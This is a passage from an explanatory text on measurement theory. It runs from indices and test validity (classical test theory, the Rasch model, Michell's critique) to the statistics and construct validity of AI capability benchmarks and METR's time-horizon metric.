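Bradburn and colleagues describe three common ways to represent a Ballung concept. The simplest is to pick one precise part of it and ignore the rest, as an income line does. The results are clear but may not transfer elsewhere. Epidemiologists, for example, define race by regional ancestry, while geneticists define it by patterns of genetic markers, so a finding about "race" in one field may not hold in the other.

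A table of indicators keeps more of a concept's meaning but makes comparison harder. The American programme Healthy People used 26 leading health indicators for 2020, up from 10 for 2010. If one country does better than another on all 26, it is healthier. If the results are mixed, Bradburn and colleagues think there is often no fact about which population is healthier, and they attribute this to the concept of health rather than to the table.

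The other option is to combine the indicators into one index. An index ranks everybody, which is useful to a government that has to divide a budget. It also makes the weights public, whereas an official who picks a region after reading a table of 26 indicators has weighted them without writing the weights down. But whoever builds the index can choose weights that give the desired answer, and a single total can hide which indicators have changed.

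A combined medical score can improve without much change in its most serious components. The Hamilton scale for depression gives up to four points for suicidal thoughts and attempts, up to six for insomnia and up to four for fidgeting. A patient who has attempted suicide can therefore score the same on these items as one who is restless and sleeps badly. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has observed that a drug could improve the total just by helping people sleep. In a large trial of blood sugar control in diabetes, intensive treatment reduced a combined count of bad outcomes by 12 per cent. Bradburn and colleagues cite the physician Ben Goldacre's finding that most of the reduction came from fewer referrals for laser treatment of the eye, rather than from fewer heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

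The Apgar score is easier to defend because it has one narrow use, helping staff judge how a newborn is coping just after birth. It gives up to two points each for breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, though the equal weights are crude. Bradburn and colleagues accept that an index can become a pinpoint concept in its own right if it proves useful for prediction or explanation, as temperature did. An index of poverty or health that predicts nothing beyond what its parts predict has not met that test, but publishing the table beside it at least lets readers try other weights.

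### Values in the definition of well-being

Deciding what to include in well-being is partly a moral choice. Suppose a woman who has been paralysed for ten years has adjusted to it and rates her satisfaction with life at 8 out of 10 every month. Her well-being is high if it means satisfaction with one's life, but lower if it also includes being able to move about and work. More interviews would not settle which definition is right, because the disagreement is about what makes a life go well.

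According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that ethical considerations matter no less than reproducibility to whether a measure of well-being is valid. These considerations depend on context, so people can apply them only case by case. A hospice might reasonably give most weight to company and freedom from pain, and a rehabilitation clinic to walking and returning to work. A single questionnaire for both would let researchers compare their patients, but would measure something neither institution was trying to improve.

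Once the hospice has decided that pain matters most, whether a new drug reduces pain is a question of fact, and a badly designed questionnaire can give the wrong answer. But the decision to put pain first needs to be justified, and patients may be better placed to do that than the researchers who write the questions.

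## Validity: whether a test measures what it is meant to measure

Researchers who use a questionnaire to test whether a drug reduces pain rely on the answers to reflect pain and not, say, how much the patients like their doctor. Psychologists and educational testers judge such an instrument by its reliability, the extent to which it gives the same result when used again, and its validity, the extent to which it measures the attribute it is meant to measure. Testers largely agree on how to calculate reliability, but they have argued since the 1950s about what validity is.

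### Reliability without validity

Measuring primary school pupils' feet would be a highly reliable but invalid test of reading. Two teachers using the same ruler would agree to within a few millimetres. The results would even put the pupils in roughly the right order, since older children have longer feet and read better. Within a single year group, though, foot length is almost unrelated to reading ability.

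Testers usually express reliability as a number between 0 and 1, which comes from classical test theory. The theory splits each score in two:

observed score = true score + error

Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. The name "true score" is misleading, because it means the average score a person would get by taking the test infinitely many times, each time as if for the first time, as Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) explain in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. It therefore includes anything that affects the person's answers every time, even if the test was not meant to measure it.

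Suppose the scores on the reading test from the earlier example have a standard deviation of 100 points, and so a variance of 10,000. Chance gives each score a standard uncertainty of about 52 points, which accounts for 2,700 of the variance, so the reliability is 0.73. Suppose 5,000 of the remaining 7,300 comes from differences in reading ability and 2,300 from independent differences in pupils' knowledge of the passages' topics. If the publisher gives the same pupils a second test on the same topics, the two sets of scores will correlate at 0.73, and the publisher could not tell from that figure that topic knowledge plays a part. If the second test used passages on unrelated topics, the correlation would be 0.50.

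Mari and colleagues match reliability fairly closely to what metrologists call precision, which is how close repeated results are to one another. They match validity to accuracy, which is how close results are to the true value. A test with low reliability cannot be highly valid, because the correlation between its scores and any attribute cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability, here 0.85.

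Raising reliability can make a test less valid. Answers to twenty questions on one passage about cricket will agree with each other more than answers to twenty questions on ten passages, but the questions will cover less of what reading involves. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, warned that high agreement among a test's questions may lower its validity. They cite a test of reasoning about data on which scores depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true". Andrew Maul later gave people questionnaire items that he had written to be uninterpretable, and the answers still did well on the usual statistical checks, including reliability. Torres Irribarra (2024), in *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined?*, takes Maul's studies as further evidence that social scientists often claim to have validly measured things they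 have defined poorly.

### Validity as a web of correlations

Testers in the early twentieth century defined validity as the correlation between a test and some outside criterion, such as later job performance. By that definition, foot length is a fairly valid reading test across a whole school, because older children have bigger feet and read better. The criterion may also be no better than the test. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first earned trust because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Psychologists later came to trust the tests over the teachers, much as people had come to trust thermometers over touch. By 1955, according to Cronbach and Meehl, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement.

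An attribute such as anxiety has no outside criterion that everyone would accept. Cronbach and Meehl call such an attribute a construct. They argue that scientists make clear what a construct is by stating the laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. They call this set of laws a nomological network. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

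Their own example is an imaginary test X, which a psychologist proposes as a measure of proneness to anxiety.

| What the psychologist compares with test X | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sweating of the palms when a student hears of failing a psychology exam | 0.50 |
| Tenseness, as rated by members of the student's fraternity | 0.45 |
| Loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
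| Score on an established anxiety scale | 0.68 |
| Social class, career aims and values | negligible |

The first result alone could also mean that test X measures academic ambition. The last row counts against this, because ambition should correlate with social class and career aims.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, rather than simply declare it valid or invalid. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two sets of scores have in common. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variance in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share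 that reflects creativity is about 36 per cent. The true share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent, a wide range that further studies can narrow.

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a check for whether the method of measurement affects the scores. If people's questionnaire ratings of their own extroversion correlate better with their ratings of their own dominance than with their families' ratings of their extroversion, the questionnaire may be measuring how people like to describe themselves.

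Psychology, however, has few laws from which to build such a network. Cronbach and Meehl admit this, and discuss a scale for "psychopathic deviate" tendencies in a widely used personality questionnaire. Scores were high among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, high school dropouts, and nurses whose supervisors found them unafraid of mental patients. Clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed these results, but Cronbach and Meehl challenge the reader to write a brief definition that covers both the hunters and the actors. Denny Borsboom, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues later wrote that no such network has ever existed for a concept like general intelligence. If they are right, a network cannot settle what "general intelligence" means, and a researcher whose prediction fails cannot tell whether the test, the other measure or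 the theory is at fault.

Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers try to quantify construct validity. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* counts more than 280 scales for the severity of depression alone.

### Validity as an argument for using the scores

From 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick treated validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions based on test scores. He wrote that a test can fall short by leaving out part of the construct it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation) or by producing scores that differ for reasons unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance).

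Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, turned this into a procedure. The tester states how the scores will be used, sets out each step in the reasoning from the pupil's answers to that use, and looks for evidence for each one. If a school uses the reading test to choose pupils for extra lessons, it assumes that the marking is correct, that pupils would do about as well on other questions of the same kind, that pupils who do badly on such questions also struggle with textbooks, and that the lessons help them. Testing the last assumption requires comparing pupils who had the lessons with similar pupils who did not. An education authority that uses the same scores to decide which teachers to dismiss needs a different argument, and the scores may be valid for one purpose but not the other.

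The American testing profession's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* follow Messick and Kane in defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use.

Borsboom objects that the definition in the *Standards* only requires a tester to convince a jury, and that having evidence for a claim does not make it true. Suppose the publisher has good evidence for its reading test in 2020, and in 2025 somebody discovers that knowledge of cricket has been raising scores all along. By that definition, the test was highly valid in 2020 and less so in 2025, although neither the questions nor the pupils changed. It seems more natural to say that the publisher was wrong about the test in 2020 but had good reasons for its view.

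A school deciding what to do in 2020 still needs an assessment of the evidence. Mari and colleagues describe Kane's approach as a way of checking validity rather than a theory of what validity is, and on that reading Borsboom's objection does not apply to it. The objection does apply to the *Standards*, which include the support in their definition of validity. The *Standards* also never define measurement, and seem to use the word interchangeably with "testing" and "assessment".

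### The attribute as a cause of the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and differences in it change the height of the mercury. Foot length fails the second condition as a test of reading ability, because learning to read does not make feet grow. Whether a test meets these conditions does not depend on what evidence anyone has.

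Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, points out that tests can be valid in this sense only if some version of scientific realism is true. Scientific realism is, roughly, the view that the unobservable things in successful theories really exist. Some useful indices would fail for a simpler reason, because the causation runs in the wrong direction. Sociologists often calculate a person's socio-economic status from income, education and occupation, so a pay rise raises the person's status but is not caused by it.

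Taken literally, the second condition also makes too many tests valid. In an arithmetic test of word problems, differences in reading ability cause some of the differences in scores, so the test would be valid for measuring reading. Excluding such cases requires asking how much of the difference in scores the attribute causes, which returns to Cronbach and Meehl's question about shares of variance.

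In his foreword to the book by Mari and colleagues, Robert Mislevy gives a reason to doubt the first condition. Readers who grew up with friendly dogs and readers who grew up with dangerous ones will understand a passage about a dog on a road differently, so a question about it can be easy for one group and hard for the other. People who read equally well by most standards may draw on different knowledge and habits. A test will always put them in some order, but that order does not show that they have different amounts of one attribute.

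### The Rasch model

Psychometricians, who study the theory of mental tests, try to make the causal claim testable by stating exactly how an attribute would produce the answers. This approach is called item response theory, and it includes the Rasch model that turned the pupil's 13 right answers into 578. Psychometricians usually write the model with θ for ability and b for difficulty:

P(correct) = e^(θ−b) / (1 + e^(θ−b))

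| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

The pupil's test had ten questions with a difficulty of −1 and ten with a difficulty of +1. The publisher estimates the pupil's ability, θ, as the value that makes the pupil's answers most probable. In the Rasch model, that is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. A pupil with an ability of 0.5 would get 12.0 right on average, one with an ability of 1.0 would get 13.8, and the average reaches 13 at 0.78.

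The standard error of the estimate, which corresponds to a standard uncertainty, comes from the same formula. A single answer is right with probability P and wrong with probability 1 − P, so its variance is P(1 − P). For this pupil, the variance is 0.12 for each easy question and 0.25 for each hard one. The variances for all 20 questions add up to 3.7, so the number of right answers has a standard deviation of √3.7, or about 1.9.

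The publisher then has to convert 1.9 answers into units of ability. The slope of the Rasch curve at any point also happens to be P(1 − P), so near this ability the expected number of right answers rises by 3.7 for each unit. Dividing gives

standard error = √3.7 / 3.7 = 1 / √3.7 = 0.52

which is 52 points on the publisher's scale. The calculation is the law of propagation of uncertainty with a single input, the number of right answers, and a sensitivity coefficient of 1/3.7. With k = 2, the pupil's result is 578 ± 104.

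The error depends on how well the questions suit the pupil. For a pupil with an ability of 4, who would get nearly everything right, the error is about 140 points. A score of 20 out of 20 gives no finite estimate of ability. Reducing the error to 10 points for the first pupil would take about 540 questions.

All of this holds only if nothing but ability and difficulty affects the answers. Suppose five of the hard questions are about a cricket passage, and each is one unit easier for pupils who know the game. A pupil who knows cricket and has an ability of 0.78 will get 1.2 more answers right on average, which raises the estimate by 33 points. The standard error rises only from 52 to 54, so the publisher would not detect the problem from it.

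### Are mental attributes quantities?

Anyone who reports a standard error of 52 points also assumes that reading ability is a quantity, with equal differences between amounts, and not just a ranking. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that psychometricians accept this hypothesis for all mental attributes without seriously trying to test it, and hardly recognise that they are doing so. He calls a science pathological when this happens. He first made the charge in 2000, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied in 2004.

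They concede that classical test theory is practically untestable, because one can always imagine the endless repetitions that define a true score, and that many psychologists just add up the answers to a questionnaire and call the total a measurement. But they deny that the charge applies to item response theory. The Rasch model makes predictions about which people will answer which questions correctly, and researchers regularly reject such models when the data do not fit. A poor fit may mean that the attribute is not a quantity, but it may also mean that the questions draw on several attributes or that the curve has another shape. They argue that this ambiguity is not a sign of pathology, because no scientist can test a hypothesis in isolation.

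Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models. He had looked through six textbooks and found several explanations for why a model might not fit, but never that the attribute might not be a quantity. Test makers also tend to drop the questions that fit badly, so a good fit among the rest proves little. In an earlier experiment, Michell wrote statements of attitude that had only an order built into them, and a model that assumes quantities still fitted people's responses almost perfectly.

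His other argument is about where the numbers come from. If pupils never guessed or slipped, each would get every question right up to the limit of their ability. For a pupil who got all ten easy questions right and none of the hard ones, the test would then show only that their ability was somewhere between −1 and +1. The figure of 0.78 is possible only because real pupils make chance errors and the publisher assumes that the probability of an error follows the Rasch curve. Michell concludes that psychometricians derive the quantity they most want from the shape of the error, which is what they know least about.

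Michell thinks there is a more direct test of whether an attribute is a quantity. The Rasch model implies certain conditions from conjoint measurement, the method of measuring without joining objects, and an attribute that has only an order need not meet them. Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept this as a useful check but doubt that failing it would prove that the attribute is not a quantity. Clever people may find one question harder than another while everyone else finds it easier, for example because clever people see a complication that the examiner missed. That would break the conditions even if intelligence were a quantity.

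The reply shows that item response models can fail, which answers the criticism of the models but does not explain the textbooks. Rejecting models does not test whether an attribute is a quantity if researchers never consider that it might not be. How much this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. If the model ranks pupils correctly, a pupil who scores 578 is ahead of one who scores 478, even if reading ability can only be ordered. But the claim that a new teaching method raised weak readers' scores by twice as much as strong readers' scores is meaningless unless equal differences on the scale represent equal differences in reading ability.

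### Which failures of validity are uncertainty

Metrologists have no separate word for validity. Mari and colleagues call the measurand the intended property and whatever the instrument responds to the effective property, and suggest that a test is ideally valid when the two are the same. Maul, Mari and colleagues (2018), in *The quality of measurement results in terms of the structural features*, compare Messick's two faults with the metrologists' concern that a result should carry information about the measurand and nothing else. Metrologists express shortfalls of this kind as definitional and instrumental uncertainty. Psychologists seldom express failures of validity as uncertainties, and could not do so for some of them.

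| Problem with the reading test | What the score reflects | Can the publisher state it as an uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils guess or slip | Reading ability, with scatter | Yes, as the standard error |
| Some pupils know about cricket | Reading ability and knowledge of cricket | Yes, if the size of the effect is known |
| Nobody has said whether pupils may use a dictionary | One of several abilities that fit the definition | Partly, as definitional uncertainty |
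| The questions ask for stated facts, but the school wants to know whether pupils grasp what a writer implies | A related ability | Only with a known relation between the two abilities |
| The items mean nothing | Perhaps a habit of ticking certain boxes | No |

If half the pupils know cricket and the publisher cannot tell which half, each score may be about 16 points too high or too low because of cricket knowledge. Adding this to the uncertainty budget raises the standard uncertainty only from 52 to 55 points. But if someone compares a school where everyone plays cricket with one where nobody does, the difference between the schools is biased by the full 33 points, however many pupils take the test.

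The case in the fourth row is like measuring the steel rod at 23 °C to find its length at 20 °C, except that it relies on a correlation instead of the law of thermal expansion. Suppose finding facts and grasping implications correlate at 0.8, and each has a standard deviation of 100 points. Someone who knew exactly how well a pupil finds facts could then predict the pupil's grasp of implications with a standard uncertainty of 60 points. This uncertainty is legitimate, and it is larger than the test's own standard error.

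A correlation is a weaker link than thermal expansion. Warming the rod changes its length by a known amount every time, whereas a teacher who drills pupils in finding facts may improve the first ability and leave the second unchanged. A statistician could predict reading ability from foot length across the whole school and state an uncertainty that was right for pupils picked at random. But a head teacher who used the prediction to see whether a new reading scheme had worked would find no effect, however good the scheme. An uncertainty based on a correlation holds for the group in which the correlation was found. It does not show that the score will change when the attribute does, which Borsboom's causal condition requires and no uncertainty budget covers.

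Definitional uncertainty is easy to confuse with a lack of validity. With definitional uncertainty, several properties fit the definition and the test measures one of them, whereas an invalid test measures something that does not fit. Which of the two applies depends on the definition. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so results that convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness convince the first that it does not. A publisher who defined the word loosely enough to cover both uses could describe the psychologists' disagreement as definitional uncertainty, and the test would become valid with no change to its questions. Katz finds that the standard works on validity offer little guidance on how to define an attribute, though the clarity of that definition limits the quality of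 any instrument.

If the attribute a test is meant to measure does not exist, there is no value for an uncertainty to describe. A psychologist could still fit a Rasch model to a questionnaire of meaningless items and calculate a standard error for each person. If the answers were consistent enough, these standard errors would be small.

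## Model capability as a measurand

Companies that build artificial intelligence test their products, most of which are large language models. These programs have learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write computer code and carry out tasks. An evaluator gives the model a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them, and reports the share it gets right. People then take the score as evidence of a capability, meaning what the model can do under stated conditions. But a score of 80 per cent can be a value of several different measurands, and its uncertainty depends on which one the evaluator intends.

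### Three measurands behind one score

Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right, and gives the same answers whenever anyone repeats the test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbered AI 800-3, distinguish two kinds of accuracy that this result could describe. Benchmark accuracy is performance on these particular 500 questions. It is exactly 80 per cent and has no sampling uncertainty, because another run would give 400 right answers again. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that resemble these. The 500 are then a sample, and another sample would have been a little easier or harder. The standard uncertainty is

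√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. Repeating the test doesn't reduce it, and halving it takes 2,000 questions.

Real models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, because they choose their words partly at random. A model with an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly is at the opposite extreme from the repeatable model.

| Model | Runs | Uncertainty of benchmark accuracy | Uncertainty of generalized accuracy |
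|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 400 questions, always wrong on 100 | 1 or 10 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Right 80% of the time on every question | 1 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Right 80% of the time on every question | 10 | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

These two models both score about 400, so a single run cannot distinguish them. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, evaluators who use the simple formula for every score therefore tend to overstate the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy.

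The choice also matters for comparisons. If another repeatable model gets 410 right, it is better on this benchmark by exactly 2 points. Suppose it solved 30 questions that the first model missed and missed 20 that the first model solved. The difference on similar questions then has a standard uncertainty of 1.4 points, so the 2-point lead is weak evidence that the second model is better in general.

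Keller and colleagues also estimate a model's latent ability, using a generalized linear mixed model, a relative of the Rasch model that treats question difficulties as random draws from a normal distribution. Ability is a third measurand, and its values differ from those of accuracy. Suppose an AI model has an 80 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, and the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 on the Rasch scale. It will get about 70 per cent of the questions right overall, because hard questions lower its chance of success more than easy ones raise it.

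On 22 models and three benchmarks, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages and had narrower intervals, but they required extra assumptions. The method also separated variation between runs from variation between questions. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent both on reading small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid, but their results on the tables varied less from run to run and more from question to question. In GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings did little to predict how hard each question was for the models.

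### From a concept to a score

Generalized accuracy still concerns questions like those in the benchmark, so anyone who concludes from it that a model is good at mathematical reasoning is making a claim about a much broader measurand. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide this inference into steps taken from the social sciences.

Evaluators start with a background concept, which includes everything people mean by a term. For mathematical reasoning, that might include calculating, finding proofs, spotting errors and choosing a promising approach. They then need a systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the term to things they can observe. One example is the ability to reach the right final answer to a word problem that takes several steps of arithmetic. From this definition they build instruments, such as the questions, the instructions to the model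 and a program that marks the answers, and they apply these to produce scores. At each stage they can check whether the result still fits the earlier stages.

Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluators often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, skipping a step in between. Their examples include several benchmarks for mathematical reasoning. Developers describe one as measuring problem-solving abilities and another as measuring AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Wallach and colleagues concede that some of these descriptions include a light version of the skipped step. But when two such benchmarks disagree, nobody can tell whether they measure different things or one of them measures badly.

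Metrologists would call the systematized concept the definition of the measurand, and leaving it out creates a definitional uncertainty that nobody has estimated. Suppose the model reached 60 of its 400 right answers by a faulty argument. Its score is 80 per cent if mathematical reasoning means getting the right answer and 68 per cent if it means getting there by valid steps. This 12-point gap is far larger than the sampling uncertainty of 1.8 points, and adding more questions would not close it.

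*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a standard form for writing such definitions and a worksheet for checking them. Teachers or mathematicians can object to a written definition without reading the marking program.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how common these gaps are. They searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and 29 specialists reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

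| What the reviewers found | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses convenient existing data for at least some of the questions | 27.0% |
| Picks at least some of the questions at random | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainties or statistical tests when comparing scores | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

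Among the papers that gave a definition, 47.8 per cent defined something whose meaning people dispute. The row on random selection matters because the 1.8 points calculated earlier are correct only if the 500 questions are a random sample of the population the evaluator has in mind. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark made from a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the results would not predict how a model handles large numbers.

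These percentages are also uncertain. Two reviewers each read a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate at best, so the exact figures matter less than the large gaps, such as the one between the share of papers that define a subject and the share that report an uncertainty.

The reviewers also examined GSM8K, a popular benchmark of primary-school mathematics word problems, and consider it generally valid for such problems. Its makers say that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a low score alone does not show which of the two a model lacks. Models also do noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training text.

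### Telling one capability from another

Psychologists check a test by asking whether it agrees with tests of the same attribute and differs from tests of other attributes. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to AI, ranking 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. The models ranked in much the same order on reasoning benchmarks as on knowledge benchmarks. The paper also predicted individual answers, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores improved the predictions by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge one, on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If these benchmarks measured reasoning and knowledge as distinct attributes, separate scores should have helped more for the mixed pairs.

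Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusing unsuitable requests, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks on which another language model marks free-form answers mostly grouped together. Benchmark scores therefore partly reflect the method of measurement, as questionnaire scores do when they measure how people like to describe themselves.

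One explanation for the overlap between reasoning and knowledge is that larger models do better at almost everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed a public collection of benchmark results and found that the standard psychological method for extracting abilities from test scores mainly recovers the size of the model. Similarly, foot length predicts reading ability across a whole school because age drives both. Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences a model's capabilities and the capabilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. It described the data more parsimoniously than the psychological method, and it predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than a rival method from computer science.

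Prediction of this kind is useful evidence, but it does not establish what the extracted capabilities are. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for Cronbach and Meehl's remedy, a network of laws connecting each construct with others. AI research can start from at least one family of laws, which relate a model's size, training text and training computation to how well it predicts the next word, but no comparable law connects next-word prediction with reasoning.

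### Faults in the instrument

A benchmark's reference answers can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each has an answer that a program can check and nobody can guess, and a typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less. At first the researchers counted several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as errors. When the specialists rechecked, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and in each of those cases Astra had been right. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50.

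With 50 problems, each wrong reference answer shifts the score by 2 percentage points. Rechecking only the problems where the model and the specialist disagree cannot reveal mistakes they share. Shared mistakes are unlikely when the answers cannot be guessed, but they are a little more plausible here because some specialists used AI tools on their solutions.

A score of 49 out of 50 is also near the top of the instrument's range. As an estimate of the model's success rate on similar problems, it has a 95 per cent interval from about 90 to almost 100 per cent, and a better model could gain only one more point. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer distinguish between models. Desai and colleagues left four of their 56 benchmarks out of the main analysis as saturated, because the best model scored hardly higher than the median one. Under the Rasch model, a question that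 a model gets right 98 per cent of the time gives less than a tenth as much information about its ability as a question it gets right half the time.

The result also depends on the conditions of the test. Chandra and colleagues tested each model with software that lets it run programs, once with web access and once without.

| Model | Right answers out of 50, with web access | Without web access |
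|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The two columns report different measurands. The score with web access is relevant to a physicist who wants an assistant, and the score without it is relevant to a developer who wants to know how much physics the model has learned. The researchers ran the full test only once per condition, and they regard the differences as well within the statistical uncertainty. GLM's better score without the web came largely from a set of linked problems, in which an early sign error made one answer after another wrong. Errors in linked problems are not independent, like those of the ten resistors calibrated against one standard, so the 50 problems provide less information than 50 separate ones would.

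The wording of the request can also affect a score. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier collection of results whose evaluators had shown the models a few worked examples before each question. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on four where the model had to write its answer in exactly the expected form. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both collections. An engineer can calculate a rod's length at 20 °C from its length at 23 °C, but nobody has a formula that converts a score obtained with one set of instructions into the score for another.

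### Hours of human work as a unit

A benchmark score means little without knowledge of the benchmark, just as a test score of 578 means little without the publisher's scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to express capability in terms everybody understands, as the time a person takes to do a task. Makers of reading tests had already tied ability scores to an outside scale in the Lexile Framework.

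METR's suite had 228 tasks from early 2026, most of them in software. Typically about four engineers attempt each task under timed conditions, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length t. Each AI model also attempts each task several times. METR then fits the formula

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where h is the length at which the chance is one half and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, plus an adjustable slope. METR calls h the 50 per cent time horizon.

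If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task of about 70 minutes and a 33 per cent chance of completing one of 40 hours. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do half a day's work. It also doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, since METR disregards how long the AI takes.

In early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the horizon doubles every four months, this interval covers more than a year of progress. It is wide because the test suite had few tasks left that were hard for the model. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those. The lengths of the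 other 26 are estimates.

In March 2026 a METR researcher tested how far the figure depended on the analysis, and METR (2026) published the results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizon of about 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Leave out the tasks that are public | falls to 7.2 hours |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | falls by up to 35% |
| Count no task as longer than eight hours | falls by 10 to 15% |
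| Allow for errors in the task lengths | falls by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

All of these changes lower the estimate, so they look more like possible systematic effects than scatter. Under the GUM, METR should correct for such effects where it can, but the researcher is unsure how large they are, and they can't simply be added up because they overlap. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. It also found that most reasonable alternatives give estimates inside the wide interval.

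The researcher also found that the estimated horizon can move in the wrong direction. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes made its performance strictly better, but lowered its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell because occasional failures at easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length.

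Human time also converts unevenly into difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty does rise this way over most of the range, but that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger one. Hours measure human work on a ratio scale, but equal ratios of hours do not always represent equal steps in AI ability.

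In November 2026, METR replaced the suite's upper end with much longer tasks, some of them open-ended, and published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The one-week horizon therefore describes tasks whose results a program can check, and reading it as a week of any professional's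 work changes the measurand.

### Capability on Finkelstein's four features

Finkelstein's four features of weak measurement come out differently for three things that evaluators report. The grades are a matter of judgement.

| Feature of weak measurement | Accuracy on a fixed benchmark | Time horizon | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear concept | No: the questions and the marking rule define it | Partly: it depends on which tasks and which people | Yes: its meaning is in dispute |
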